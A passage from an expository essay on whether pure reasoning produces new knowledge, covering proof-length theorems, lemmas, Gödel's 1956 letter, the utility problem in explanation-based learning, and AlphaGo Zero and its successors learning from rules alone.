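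People also seem to gain from reasoning without new input. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026) cites a 1989 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues in which students who explained worked examples to themselves more often were better at solving later problems. This is weak evidence by itself, because more able students may explain more. But if we define knowledge so that students know everything their premises imply from the start, self-explanation could have no effect.

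The closure gets the last column right for every possible budget, which no measurement of reach at a single budget can do, so it is the right notion for showing that something is impossible. The ceiling argument needs more than that. If "new knowledge" means an addition to the closure, premise 2 is true, but premise 3 then implies that the improvement of the mathematician with the laptop cannot continue without limit, and nothing in the definition shows how soon it would stop. If "new knowledge" means an addition to reach, premise 2 is false.

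## How much it can cost to find a consequence

What a system can prove in practice depends on how much computation it has and how well it uses it. Suppose a proof takes twenty steps, and at each step the system can choose among ten moves, only one of which is right. There are 10^20 sequences of twenty moves, and a program that tries a million of them per second would need about three million years to try them all. If a policy ranks the ten moves and always puts the right one in its top two, the program only has to try those two at each step. That leaves 2^20 sequences, or 1,048,576, which it can try in about a second. The axioms and rules have not changed, so the closure is the same, but the search is about 10^14 times shorter.

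With a limit of a million sequences, the program without a policy can cover every proof of up to six steps, and the program with the policy can cover almost twenty. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A forty-step proof leaves 2^40 sequences even with the policy, which would take nearly two weeks to search. The policy also has to be very reliable. If the right move is in its top two 95% of the time at each step, the chance that this holds for all twenty steps is only about 36%. A safer program would therefore use the policy to decide which moves to try first and keep the others for later. It could then still find every proof, but it would take much longer to find those that need a move the policy ranks low.

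### Checking a proof and finding one

Checking a proof is easy, because a program only has to confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Pudlak's survey *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998) requires only one property of every formal notion of proof, which is that a program can tell in polynomial time whether a text is a proof of a given statement.

Finding a proof looks much harder than checking one. A program can always decide whether a statement F has a proof of at most n symbols by checking every string of up to n symbols, but with an alphabet of fifty symbols there are about 10^170 strings of length 100.

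In March 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann to ask how quickly a machine could determine whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. The letter, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956), defines φ(n) as the number of steps the best possible machine needs for the hardest formula. If φ(n) grew only in proportion to n or n², Gödel wrote, machines could do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions "apart from formulating the axioms". A mathematician could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem any further. For example, if φ(n) were exactly n², a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second could determine in one second whether a statement has a proof of up to a billion symbols.

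Gödel thought it entirely possible that φ(n) grows this slowly. The only lower bound he knew was that φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n. He also pointed out that mathematicians had improved on trial and error by as much in other problems, such as working out whether a number leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by a given prime. He wondered whether testing if a number is prime might be another case. A polynomial-time test found in 2002 showed that it is, but nobody has published a comparably fast method for finding a number's factors on an ordinary computer.

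The letter came to light around 1989, and Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that its question can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Gödel's question belongs to NP if we measure running time against n, because a program can quickly check a proof of n symbols. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that the question is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. This holds even in propositional logic, which has only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", and where a program can settle any statement by working through a truth table. So finding proofs can take a lot of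 computation even in a system where every question has a computable answer.

Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Leonid Levin described a universal search that is within a constant factor of the fastest possible program for problems of this kind, but nobody knows how fast the fastest program is. Buss proved Gödel's lower bound, which is roughly n steps to decide whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. Suppose a machine could decide this in far fewer steps. One can then write a formula which states that the machine will not accept that same formula within that time. If the machine accepts it, the formula is false, so the machine has wrongly reported a proof. If the machine doesn't accept it, the formula is true, and a record of the machine's run is short enough to turn into a proof of at most n symbols, so the machine has missed a proof.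 The obvious method takes exponentially many steps, and the true minimum could be anywhere between that and Gödel's bound.

*Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) argues against Gödel's optimism from two premises. The first is that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together. The second is that some of this difficulty lies in deciding whether a proof of moderate length exists. If both are true, no program can reliably decide this in time close to n or n². The first premise is the crucial one, and it rests on how hard mathematics has been so far.

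### No computable limit on the length of a proof

Gödel's scheme also requires somebody to choose n. No formula lets us compute, from a statement's length, a limit on the length of proof it could need, either in pure first-order logic (the ordinary logic of "all" and "some") or in arithmetic.

No computable function f guarantees that every provable statement of m symbols in first-order logic has a proof of at most f(m) symbols. If one did, a program could decide whether any statement is provable by computing f(m) and checking every string up to that length. If none of them were a proof, the statement would have no proof. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide provability in first-order logic.

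For any computable function, however fast it grows, infinitely many provable statements have a shortest proof that is longer than the function's value at the statement's length. Take a tower of 2s, where each 2 is the exponent of the one below it. A tower of three has the value 16, a tower of four has the value 65,536, and a tower of five is a number with 19,729 digits. For infinitely many values of m, some provable statement of m symbols has no proof shorter than a tower of m 2s.

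A program that tries strings in order of length will still eventually find a proof of every provable statement. But some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, so until the program finds a proof, we can't tell whether the statement has a long proof or none. Stopping at some very large n, as Gödel suggested, is therefore only a choice about when to give up, and a failed search doesn't show that the statement lies outside the closure.

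This limit applies to subjects like arithmetic, which have infinitely many objects and a language rich enough to describe computations. It does not apply to the cup example, whose closure contains only ten plain statements that a program can list, or to chess, which has a finite number of positions.

### A new axiom can shorten old proofs

Twenty years before the letter, Gödel had published a short note on how moving to a stronger system affects the length of proofs. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, covers only numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. Each system proves everything that the one below it does. Gödel claimed that each also shortens some of the old proofs so much that no computable function can bound the number of steps in the weaker system's shortest proof, given the number of steps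 in the stronger system's proof.

Gödel did not give a proof. Andrzej Mostowski (1952) and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski (1971) proved the version that counts symbols instead of steps. Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994) gave the first publicly known proof of the version that counts steps in ordinary arithmetic, with addition and multiplication. This result is stronger than a computable speed-up, because there is a family of statements, all provable in the weaker system, that the stronger system proves within one fixed number of steps, while no fixed number is enough for the weaker one.

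Pudlak reproduces a short argument by Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski. Take a theory T that contains some basic arithmetic, and an axiom A that T cannot prove. For any statement B, T proves "A or B" exactly when T together with "not A" proves B. If A is added to T as an axiom, "A or B" has a proof of a couple of lines for every B. Suppose a computable function could turn the length of that short proof into an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof in T, whenever T has one. A program could then compute the limit, check every string up to it, and so decide whether T together with "not A" proves B. No program can decide this for a theory with that much arithmetic, so no such function exists.

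The statements "A or B" are contrived, but Pudlak also gives a family that is easier to interpret. For each number N, the family includes the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than N symbols. If T is consistent, it can prove each of these statements, at worst by checking every string of fewer than N symbols. The length of the shortest proof grows at least as fast as some fixed power of N, so for N = 10^(10^100) no computer could store it. If the consistency of T is added as an axiom, the proof only has to be about as long as the number of digits in N.

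When a person gives a system a new axiom, the axiom adds statements to the system's deductive closure. It also brings within the system's search budget some statements that the system could already prove in principle. The closure doesn't count this second effect, which is a reason to doubt that it is the right measure of what outside input is worth.

The same thing can happen even when the relevant part of the closure doesn't change. Gödel–Bernays set theory extends the standard Zermelo–Fraenkel theory (ZF) with classes, which are collections that may be too large to be sets. The two theories prove the same statements about sets, but Pudlak shows that some of these statements have short proofs in the extended theory, while their shortest proofs in ZF are longer by a tower of exponentials.

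### What a lemma saves

A lemma is a statement proved once and then used in later proofs. Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that in pure logic every proof with lemmas can be turned into one without them, so lemmas don't increase what a system can prove. But removing them can make a proof very much longer.

On an endless ladder, you can reach rung 0, and from any rung you can climb to the next. Without lemmas, a proof that you can reach rung 1,048,576 has to apply the climbing rule 1,048,576 times. With lemmas, the proof can first show that you can climb two rungs from anywhere, by using the rule twice, and then that you can climb four, by using the two-rung lemma twice. The twentieth lemma of this kind shows that you can climb 1,048,576 rungs from anywhere, and applying it to rung 0 completes the proof. This proof uses a rule or a lemma only 41 times.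 *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) uses a version of this example to show how lemmas shorten proofs.

In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found statements for which lemmas save much more than this. We can describe Pudlak's version of the proof with the same ladder. Call a number x good if you can climb 2^x rungs from any rung. Zero is good, because you can always climb one rung. If x is good then so is x + 1, because climbing 2^x rungs twice takes you up 2^(x+1). The good numbers therefore obey the same two facts as the rungs, so they form their own ladder and we can repeat the argument. Call x very good if adding 2^x to any good number gives another good number. If x is very good then 2^x is good, so you can reach rung 2^(2^x). Each further layer of definitions adds another exponential, and the proof stays short if we write the definitions carefully.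 Six layers are enough to reach rung 2^65,536, the number with 19,729 digits.

A proof without lemmas can only apply the climbing rule to particular rungs, and it has to do so for every rung below the target. If it left out rung 5, for example, every fact it used would also be true of a broken ladder on which you can reach rung 5 but nothing above it. The proof's conclusion is false for that ladder, so the proof would be invalid. A proof for the target given above therefore needs at least 2^65,536 lines.

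No fixed number of nested exponentials bounds how much longer a proof can get when its lemmas are removed. The growth does have a computable bound, which is a tower of exponentials whose height depends on the original proof. By contrast, no computable function bounds how much new axioms can shorten proofs.

In his 1984 paper *Don't eliminate cut*, George Boolos gave a valid inference whose proof fits on a few pages if it uses lemmas. A proof without lemmas also exists mathematically, but it could not fit in the physical universe. Aryal (2026) discusses Boolos's paper in *Studying proof data with proof theory*.

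A stored lemma therefore leaves the closure C unchanged but can greatly extend the reach R(S, B). With a budget of 50 applications, a system that uses only the climbing rule can get to rung 50, while a system that builds lemmas can get to rung 2^24, over 16 million. If it stores the lemmas, it can get there again in one application. The rule for recognising cups was also a stored lemma, although it only cut four applications to one. DeJong and Mooney hoped that a program could use each stored plan as a single step in later reasoning. Such a plan would serve as a lemma, and these theorems show how large the gain can be in principle.

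### Worst cases and ordinary mathematics

None of these results shows that the problems people care about are hard to solve. Gödel's φ(n) is the number of steps needed for the hardest formula, so it could grow exponentially while most useful formulas stay easy. Programs regularly solve large practical cases of NP-complete problems such as scheduling. The theorems about proof length concern statements that logicians built to require long proofs.

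Logicians would like to show that a famous open conjecture, such as the claim that P and NP differ, has no short proof in ZF, but Pudlak calls this "a very distant goal". They can prove that proofs must be long only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. For example, resolution, a method that many automated provers use, needs exponentially long proofs of the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Systems with lemmas have short proofs of it. Even if somebody proved that a conjecture has no short proof in ZF, there might be a short proof with a plausible extra axiom.

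Mathlib is a large library of human-written mathematics in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) replaced every definition and lemma in Mathlib with its contents, down to the most basic terms. The longest item came to about 10^104 terms. An item's written length stayed about the same however many layers of definitions it rested on, but its unfolded length roughly doubled with each layer. Each unfolded length is for one particular proof, and a shorter proof from the basic terms might exist.

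Aryal studied the intermediate claims stated and used within individual proofs in the same library. About 74% of these claims are used only once, so they help to organise the proof without shortening it. A few proofs would grow by a factor of 2^300 or more without their claims, but in every collection that Aryal measured, reusing claims could halve the length of at most 2.3% of proofs. The two findings are compatible because most of the saving in mathlib comes from many layers that each save a little, and very little comes from any single proof.

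Aksenov and colleagues also argue that lemmas would not help everywhere. They treat a deduction as a string of symbols and a lemma as an abbreviation for part of the string. If the order of the symbols doesn't matter, a few abbreviations can shorten strings greatly, just as we can write 1,000,000 instead of a million strokes. If the order does matter, the number of possible strings grows so fast that there are too few short abbreviations to cover them. Some strings then can't be shortened by more than a constant factor, even with a fairly large library. The measurements from mathlib fit the first model, and Aksenov and colleagues conclude that human mathematics is a small and unusually compressible part of everything that follows from the axioms. If so, lemmas would help a system that works on the problems people care about. But mathlib contains only what people have managed to prove and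 thought worth keeping, so it is poor evidence about consequences that nobody has found.

### Choosing a lemma

A short proof can be hard to find. In a proof without lemmas, every formula is part of the statement to be proved, with particular terms filled in, so a program can limit its search to formulas of that form. A lemma can be any statement, and the goal may contain no hint of it. "From any rung you can climb four rungs" is easy to think of, but the definition of a good number is much harder.

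Current AI systems seem to be worse than people at choosing intermediate claims that shorten a proof. Aryal took a random sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs and found that 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. The claims in the AI-written proofs achieved only 31% of the shortening available from reusing repeated parts, against 73% in mathlib. Part of this gap comes from automated tools that write long, repetitive passages. Among proofs that don't use these tools, the claims achieved 55% of the available shortening in the AI-written proofs and 86% in mathlib. Mathlib is also a demanding comparison, because its contributors review and shorten each other's proofs. The measure counts only exact repetition, so it misses the general lemmas that mathematicians value most.

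Storing even a good lemma adds to a system's search, because the lemma is one more move to consider at every step. Without the policy, the earlier proof with twenty steps and ten choices at each has 10^20 possible sequences. A stored lemma that replaces ten steps shortens the proof to eleven steps with eleven choices at each, which reduces the number of sequences to about 3 × 10^11. But if the system has stored a thousand lemmas and only this one is useful, there are 1,010 choices at each of the eleven steps, or about 10^33 sequences. That is ten trillion times as many as before the system stored anything.

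## Learning that only speeds up search, and when it slows search down

In the 1980s, people building programs that learn by explanation found that a stored rule, like a stored lemma, can add more computing time than it saves.

### Moving the test into the generator

Dietterich's theory of symbol-level learning starts from a crude problem solver, in which a generator produces candidate answers and a test recognises a correct one. Moving part of the test into the generator can speed up the program, because the generator then stops producing candidates that would fail that part. Dietterich claimed that every improvement to such a program consists of moves like this, which he called test incorporation.

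His example is sorting. Suppose the task is to put 7, 2, 9 and 4 in ascending order. A naive generator produces all 24 orderings, and a test checks each one. The test has two parts: the first number must be no larger than any other, and the rest of the list must itself be in order. With the first part moved into the generator, the program finds the smallest number, 2, which takes three comparisons, puts it first, and generates only the six orderings of 7, 9 and 4 to go after it. The same step on those three numbers puts 4 next and leaves two orderings, and one more comparison leaves a single ordering. The program has become selection sort, a standard textbook method. Its only candidate is always right, so it no longer needs a test. For ten numbers it makes 45 comparisons, while the naive program may have to go through 3,628,800 orderings.

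Both programs return the same list, so nothing has changed at the knowledge level. The naive program already had a full description of a sorted list, but used it only to reject wrong answers. LEX2 made the same kind of improvement when it used the condition that no integral sign remains to work out which moves were worth making.

In *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* (1986), James Bennett and Dietterich tried to derive the standard general-purpose search methods by moving tests into the generator, but they failed for hill climbing. Hill climbing looks for the highest point in a landscape by taking any step that leads upwards and stopping when there is none. It is sure to find that point only if the landscape has a single hill and no flat stretches. The naive test checks that no other point is higher, and the generator only steps from a point to its neighbours, so neither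 contains the fact that there is a single hill with no flat stretches. Someone has to notice that checking the neighbours is enough on such a landscape, and rewrite the test, before any more of it can be moved into the generator.

*The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving* (Dietterich and Bennett) gives a simpler case. A program must find all pairs of full brothers in a database that records people's parents and sexes. Its test asks for two different males who share a mother and a father. A programmer can make the search much faster by moving parts of the test, but cannot produce a program this way that stops looking for a person's parents after finding two, because the test does not contain the fact that people have only two parents. Adding this fact would save time without changing any of the program's answers. Some speed-ups therefore need outside input, even though an observer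 who looks only at the answers would see no gain in knowledge.

The test also has to reveal something about why a candidate fails. A good combination safe only opens or stays shut, so a thief can do no better than try the combinations one by one without repeating any. In the game of guessing a number from 1 to 100, a player who is told "too high" or "too low" can halve the range each time and finish within seven guesses, while a player who is told only "yes" or "no" could need a hundred.

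Dietterich and Bennett then imagined a second program that would improve the first automatically. A fully general version is impossible, because no program can always determine whether two other programs give the same outputs. A limited version can still spend more time on an improvement than the improvement saves. They proposed a third program to manage the second, a fourth to manage the third, and so on, in an infinite series that they knew nobody could build. They claimed that each incorporation improves performance or at least does no harm, but experiments soon showed that learned rules can easily do harm.

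### The utility problem

PRODIGY learned control rules, which tell it what to try or avoid at a decision. For example, suppose it has to build a tower with block A on block B and B on block C. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again to move B. By explaining why this effort was wasted, it can learn to build from the bottom up.

PRODIGY has to compare a rule's conditions with the current situation at every decision where the rule might apply, and most of the time it doesn't apply. Proofs also tend to yield long and complicated conditions. In *Improving the effectiveness of explanation based learning*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1986) recognised this as a reason to rewrite learned rules in a simpler form. A program that keeps storing correct rules can therefore become slower with experience, which researchers call the utility problem.

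Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, had PRODIGY weigh the costs and benefits of each rule it learned. The measure is:

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average match cost

A rule's utility is the search time it saves when it applies, multiplied by the share of checks in which it applies, minus the time each check takes. Suppose a rule steers the program away from a dead end that would take 200 milliseconds to explore, applies in one check out of a hundred, and takes 3 milliseconds to check. Its utility is 200 × 0.01 − 3 = −1 millisecond. Over 10,000 decisions, the program saves 20 seconds of search but spends 30 seconds checking the rule. Although the rule's advice is always right, the program runs faster without it. If the program can simplify the rule's conditions so that a check takes half a millisecond, the utility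 rises to +1.5 milliseconds and the rule is worth keeping.

Utility also depends on which other rules the program has. Suppose two rules avoid the same dead end and each takes 1 millisecond to check. Either rule alone saves a net 1 millisecond per check. Once the program has one of them, the other saves nothing and adds a millisecond every time it is checked. Jonathan Gratch and Gerald DeJong built *COMPOSER* (1992) to deal with this. It ran inside PRODIGY and replaced the original estimates with a statistical procedure that used randomly drawn training problems to estimate a rule's benefit given the rules the planner already had.

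### What PRODIGY gained

Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and job-shop scheduling, which means assigning jobs to machines. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, summarizes the results reported in Minton's book. Over several hundred randomly generated problems, PRODIGY was consistently two to three times as fast with its learned rules as without them, and nearly as fast as with hand-written rules. It kept only about 20% of the rules it generated and discarded the rest because they took more time to use than they saved. Minton also measured the separate effects of simplifying the rules' conditions and discarding rules, and found that PRODIGY's performance depended on both.

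Minton also compared control rules with macros, which store a whole sequence of moves as one move. Control rules narrow a search, as a policy does, while macros shorten it, as lemmas do. Control rules did better in two of the three domains. Zito-Wolf warns against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because PRODIGY has to express a macro as a string of separate preferences, which puts macros at a disadvantage.

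A factor of two or three is small compared with what theory allows. A rule that removes some of the choices at every step should help more as problems get longer, but Zito-Wolf notes that the data do not clearly show this. He could not tell whether the cause was the testing method, the way the book presents the data, or PRODIGY itself. If the gain is a constant factor, it lets the program search only slightly deeper. When each extra step doubles the search, a program three times as fast can search less than two steps deeper in the same time.

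Most of PRODIGY's useful rules came from failures and from goals that interfered with each other, and few from successes. Oren Etzioni's *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) attributes the method's results to whether an explanation is recursive, meaning that it repeats the same reasoning. An explanation of how to build a five-block tower repeats one argument for each block, so a rule made from it may fit only towers of five, and the program would need another rule for six. The explanation of a failure is often short, such as that the robot cannot pick up a block while holding another. Etzioni's theory also predicts that in some cases STATIC, a program that transforms the problem definition directly, can match what PRODIGY learned from practice.

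PRODIGY also needed help from people. Minton ordered the training problems from easy to hard, because the system learned overly specific rules from complicated problems. Simplifying the rules' conditions relied partly on domain-specific knowledge. Zito-Wolf points out that nobody measured how much of the gain depended on this.

### A rule that contains a search

Chunking in Soar has the same weakness. Bennett and Dietterich describe it as a simple kind of test incorporation, since what Soar learns while working on a subgoal goes into the part that proposes its later moves. In 1990, Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom showed that chunking could cut the number of steps Soar took and still make it run much more slowly, because some chunks, which they called expensive chunks, took so much work to match.

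For example, suppose Soar finds a route of ten roads on a road map and stores a chunk whose conditions are that a road leads from here to some junction, another road leads from there to a second junction, and so on until the tenth road reaches the destination. If four roads leave every junction, there are 4^10, or about a million, sequences of roads that might satisfy these conditions. The matcher may have to go through most of them to find out whether the chunk applies. Soar counts this as a single step, but the matcher is repeating the search that the chunk was supposed to replace.

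Tambe and his colleagues proposed restricting the language in which Soar writes its conditions. If each junction can have only one value for each property, such as one "road north" and one "road east", the matcher has no alternatives to try, and the time needed to check a chunk grows only in proportion to its number of conditions. The chunks become less general, so Soar needs more of them to cover the same situations. The restriction therefore limits the time spent checking each chunk, but not the total time as the number of chunks grows.

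### A learner that reached its limit

Prasad Tadepalli and Balas Natarajan gave a formal account of speed-up learning in 1996. The learner receives a full description of the domain, including the legal moves and the goal, so it has nothing left to learn at the knowledge level. It also receives randomly chosen problems with their solutions. It succeeds if it runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, produces a problem solver that also runs in polynomial time and fails on only a small share of new problems of the same kind. This is close to Valiant's definition of learning, except that the learner acquires a fast method for something it could already do slowly.

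One of their two test cases was the eight-puzzle, a 3 × 3 frame with eight sliding tiles and one gap. It has 181,440 solvable positions. Richard Korf had shown in 1985 that a program can solve all of them with a table of 35 macros. Each macro moves one piece from a particular square to its proper place and ends with every previously placed piece back where it belongs. The program places the gap and then the first six tiles, using at most one macro for each, which leaves the last two tiles already in place. Once the table is complete, practice can shorten the solutions but cannot increase the number of positions the program can solve.

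This is what the ceiling argument predicts, and it happened because the domain is small and very regular. In LEX2, PRODIGY and Soar, by contrast, researchers reported that the obstacle was the cost of searching or of matching rules, and none of these systems ran out of consequences to find. A defender of the ceiling argument can reply that their closures were narrow too. Zito-Wolf calls PRODIGY's domains "simple micro-worlds" and emphasises that every rule it learns must follow from its theory of the domain and of its own problem solver. It cannot form a general category from examples or invent a new concept such as "above" to generalise "on top of". With unlimited computation, PRODIGY would have learned to stack blocks perfectly, but it would have learned nothing outside that domain.

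The domain's narrowness limited the value of success, but it doesn't explain why progress stopped where it did. Even a narrow domain can take too much computation to master completely. Finding the best job-shop schedule is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no set of learned rules can find the best schedule quickly in every case. A learner that knew only the rules of scheduling could keep improving for as long as it found new kinds of scheduling problems that it could solve faster.

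## Superhuman game play learned from the rules alone

Board games are the cleanest test of premise 3, the claim that improvement without limit needs new knowledge, because a program that has the rules has nothing left to gain at the knowledge level. They can show how far a program improves without new information, and whether it stops because it plays perfectly or because further search takes too much computation. They cannot test the "without limit" part of the claim, because no player can do better than perfect play.

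Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program already contained the main idea of its successors. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and worked backwards to a score for the current position. In one experiment, the program stored each position with this score. When a later search reached a stored position, it could use the stored score, which took several further moves into account, so the program looked deeper with the same amount of computation. In another experiment, the program adjusted the formula's weights after each move so that the formula's score for a position, without looking ahead, came closer to the score from looking ahead.

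After eight to ten hours of play, the program played better than Samuel. Its formula added up 16 features of a position, but the program picked them from a list of 38 that Samuel had written, and he knew of no satisfactory way for it to invent its own.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. There are about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo's training began with records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped this step and learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves (DeepMind, 2017).

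*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a loop between a neural network and a search. The network takes in the position and the moves that led to it. It outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which estimates who will win. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had a separate network for each output. The network's weights are random at the start, so both outputs are worthless at first.

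To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the position on the board and keeps a tree of the positions it has looked at. Each simulation goes down the tree until it reaches a new position and runs the network on it. It then uses the resulting value to update the average value of every move on the path. On the way down, the simulation always takes the move with the highest total of

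average value + c × probability × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

The second part is a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely and that the search has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and the search has already run 100 simulations on a position with three possible moves:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.582 |
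| B | 0.40 | 31 | 0.40 | 0.525 |
| C | 0.10 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.650 |

The next simulation tries C, although the network gave it a probability of only 10%. If C keeps turning out well, the search runs more simulations on it. Suppose A, B and C end up with 160, 80 and 1,360 of the 1,600 simulations. The search then gives them probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%, which the program uses to choose its move.

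The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the following quantity on positions from recent games:

(z − v)² − π·log p + a small penalty on large weights

Here z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the value the network predicted. The search produces the probabilities π, and the network produces the probabilities p. The first term pulls v towards z, and the second pulls p towards π.

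After this training, the network may give C a probability near 85% in one run, a judgement that previously took 1,600 runs. The next search of a similar position can then use its 1,600 simulations to look further down the line that starts with C. That search finds better moves again, which become the network's next target. Test incorporation also moved the results of checking into the part that proposes moves, but it kept every answer correct, whereas the network's probabilities are only estimates.

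The final score is the only source of truth in this loop. Even a game between random players has a winner, so the network can first learn to judge positions near the end of a game. The search then extends those judgements to earlier positions.

### Strength with and without search

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, taking roughly 0.4 seconds per move. After 36 hours it had overtaken the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, using four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) against its opponent's 48. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master's training had started with human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

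Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, giving each five seconds per move. A lead of 200 points on this scale corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
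| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The player in the last row picks whichever move the network rates as most likely, without looking ahead. It still comes within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors. Training therefore made the network alone nearly as strong as the earlier program's network and search together. Adding search to the finished network still raised its rating by 2,130 points.

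For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to imitate a large set of expert human moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but within the first 24 hours of training the self-taught program had worked out enough from the rules to beat it.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, long chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero only mastered them much later in training.

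Nobody gave the program new information about Go during these runs. Everything it gained was already in the closure of the rules, yet it went from random moves to beating the strongest players in the world. Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that large improvements need knowledge from outside the closure.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero removed most of the Go-specific elements. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied one program with nearly identical settings to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. They trained a separate network for each game, on 44 million games of chess and 24 million of shogi.

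The published version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), appeared a year later and reports longer matches. In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 TPUs generating games in parallel. A single TPU would have needed about five years for chess and nearly 180 years for Go.

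AlphaZero searched 60,000 chess positions per second, and Stockfish searched 60 million. AlphaZero still outscored Stockfish when given a tenth of the thinking time, which meant it searched about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Most of the positions Stockfish searched were in lines that AlphaZero's policy would have skipped. Both programs had the same rules, so the difference in their play came entirely from how well they searched.

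DeepMind's MuZero removed the rules from the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) lists three things that AlphaZero's search took from the rules: the position that follows each move, the legal moves in it, and whether the game has ended. MuZero replaced all three with a network that learns to predict the consequences of moves. One part of the network turns the board into a list of numbers, another updates the list for each imagined move, and a third predicts the policy and value from it. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as they lead to good predictions.

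MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go with a smaller network. It also learned 57 Atari video games without being given any rules, and beat the best previous learning program in 42 of them.

MuZero still depended on the rules, because it learned from real games in which a program enforced them. The program gave it the legal moves for the current position and the winner at the end. In Dietterich's terms, MuZero gained knowledge from outside, while AlphaZero had all of it from the start. The two ended up about equally strong, which suggests that nearly all of the work was finding the consequences of the rules rather than learning them.

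### What people built in

"Learned from the rules alone" is shorthand. Before the first game, people had supplied:

- An exact simulator. AlphaZero can calculate the position after any sequence of moves without error, as often as it likes.
- A win condition that a program can apply. Human scoring in Go is not well defined until the players have settled the borders of their territory, so AlphaGo Zero's training used a version of the rules that can score any final position.
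- An encoding of the board. The network receives a stack of grids of the same shape as the board, and in chess these include the state of castling and the number of times a position has recurred.
- The search algorithm and the network design. The tree search came from earlier Go programs and the network from image recognition.
- Computation, at a scale that few organisations could afford in 2017.

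AlphaGo Zero also turned each position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board, which does not change the game in Go. AlphaZero did not do this, because chess and shogi lack these symmetries.

*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) argues that DeepMind's systems have a great deal of built-in structure and that the company was wrong to describe them as starting from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, treats thinking as a product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. DeepMind's programmers wrote the tree search into the system and chose network layers that recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board. The team also included Fan Hui, a professional Go player.

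Marcus compares these systems with an earlier DeepMind program for Atari games, which received only the screen, the score and the joystick, and had no tree search. He suspects that the Atari program would have failed at Go. If so, part of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from the structure people had added. He also thinks DeepMind would be unlikely to match its results if it really removed the human knowledge.

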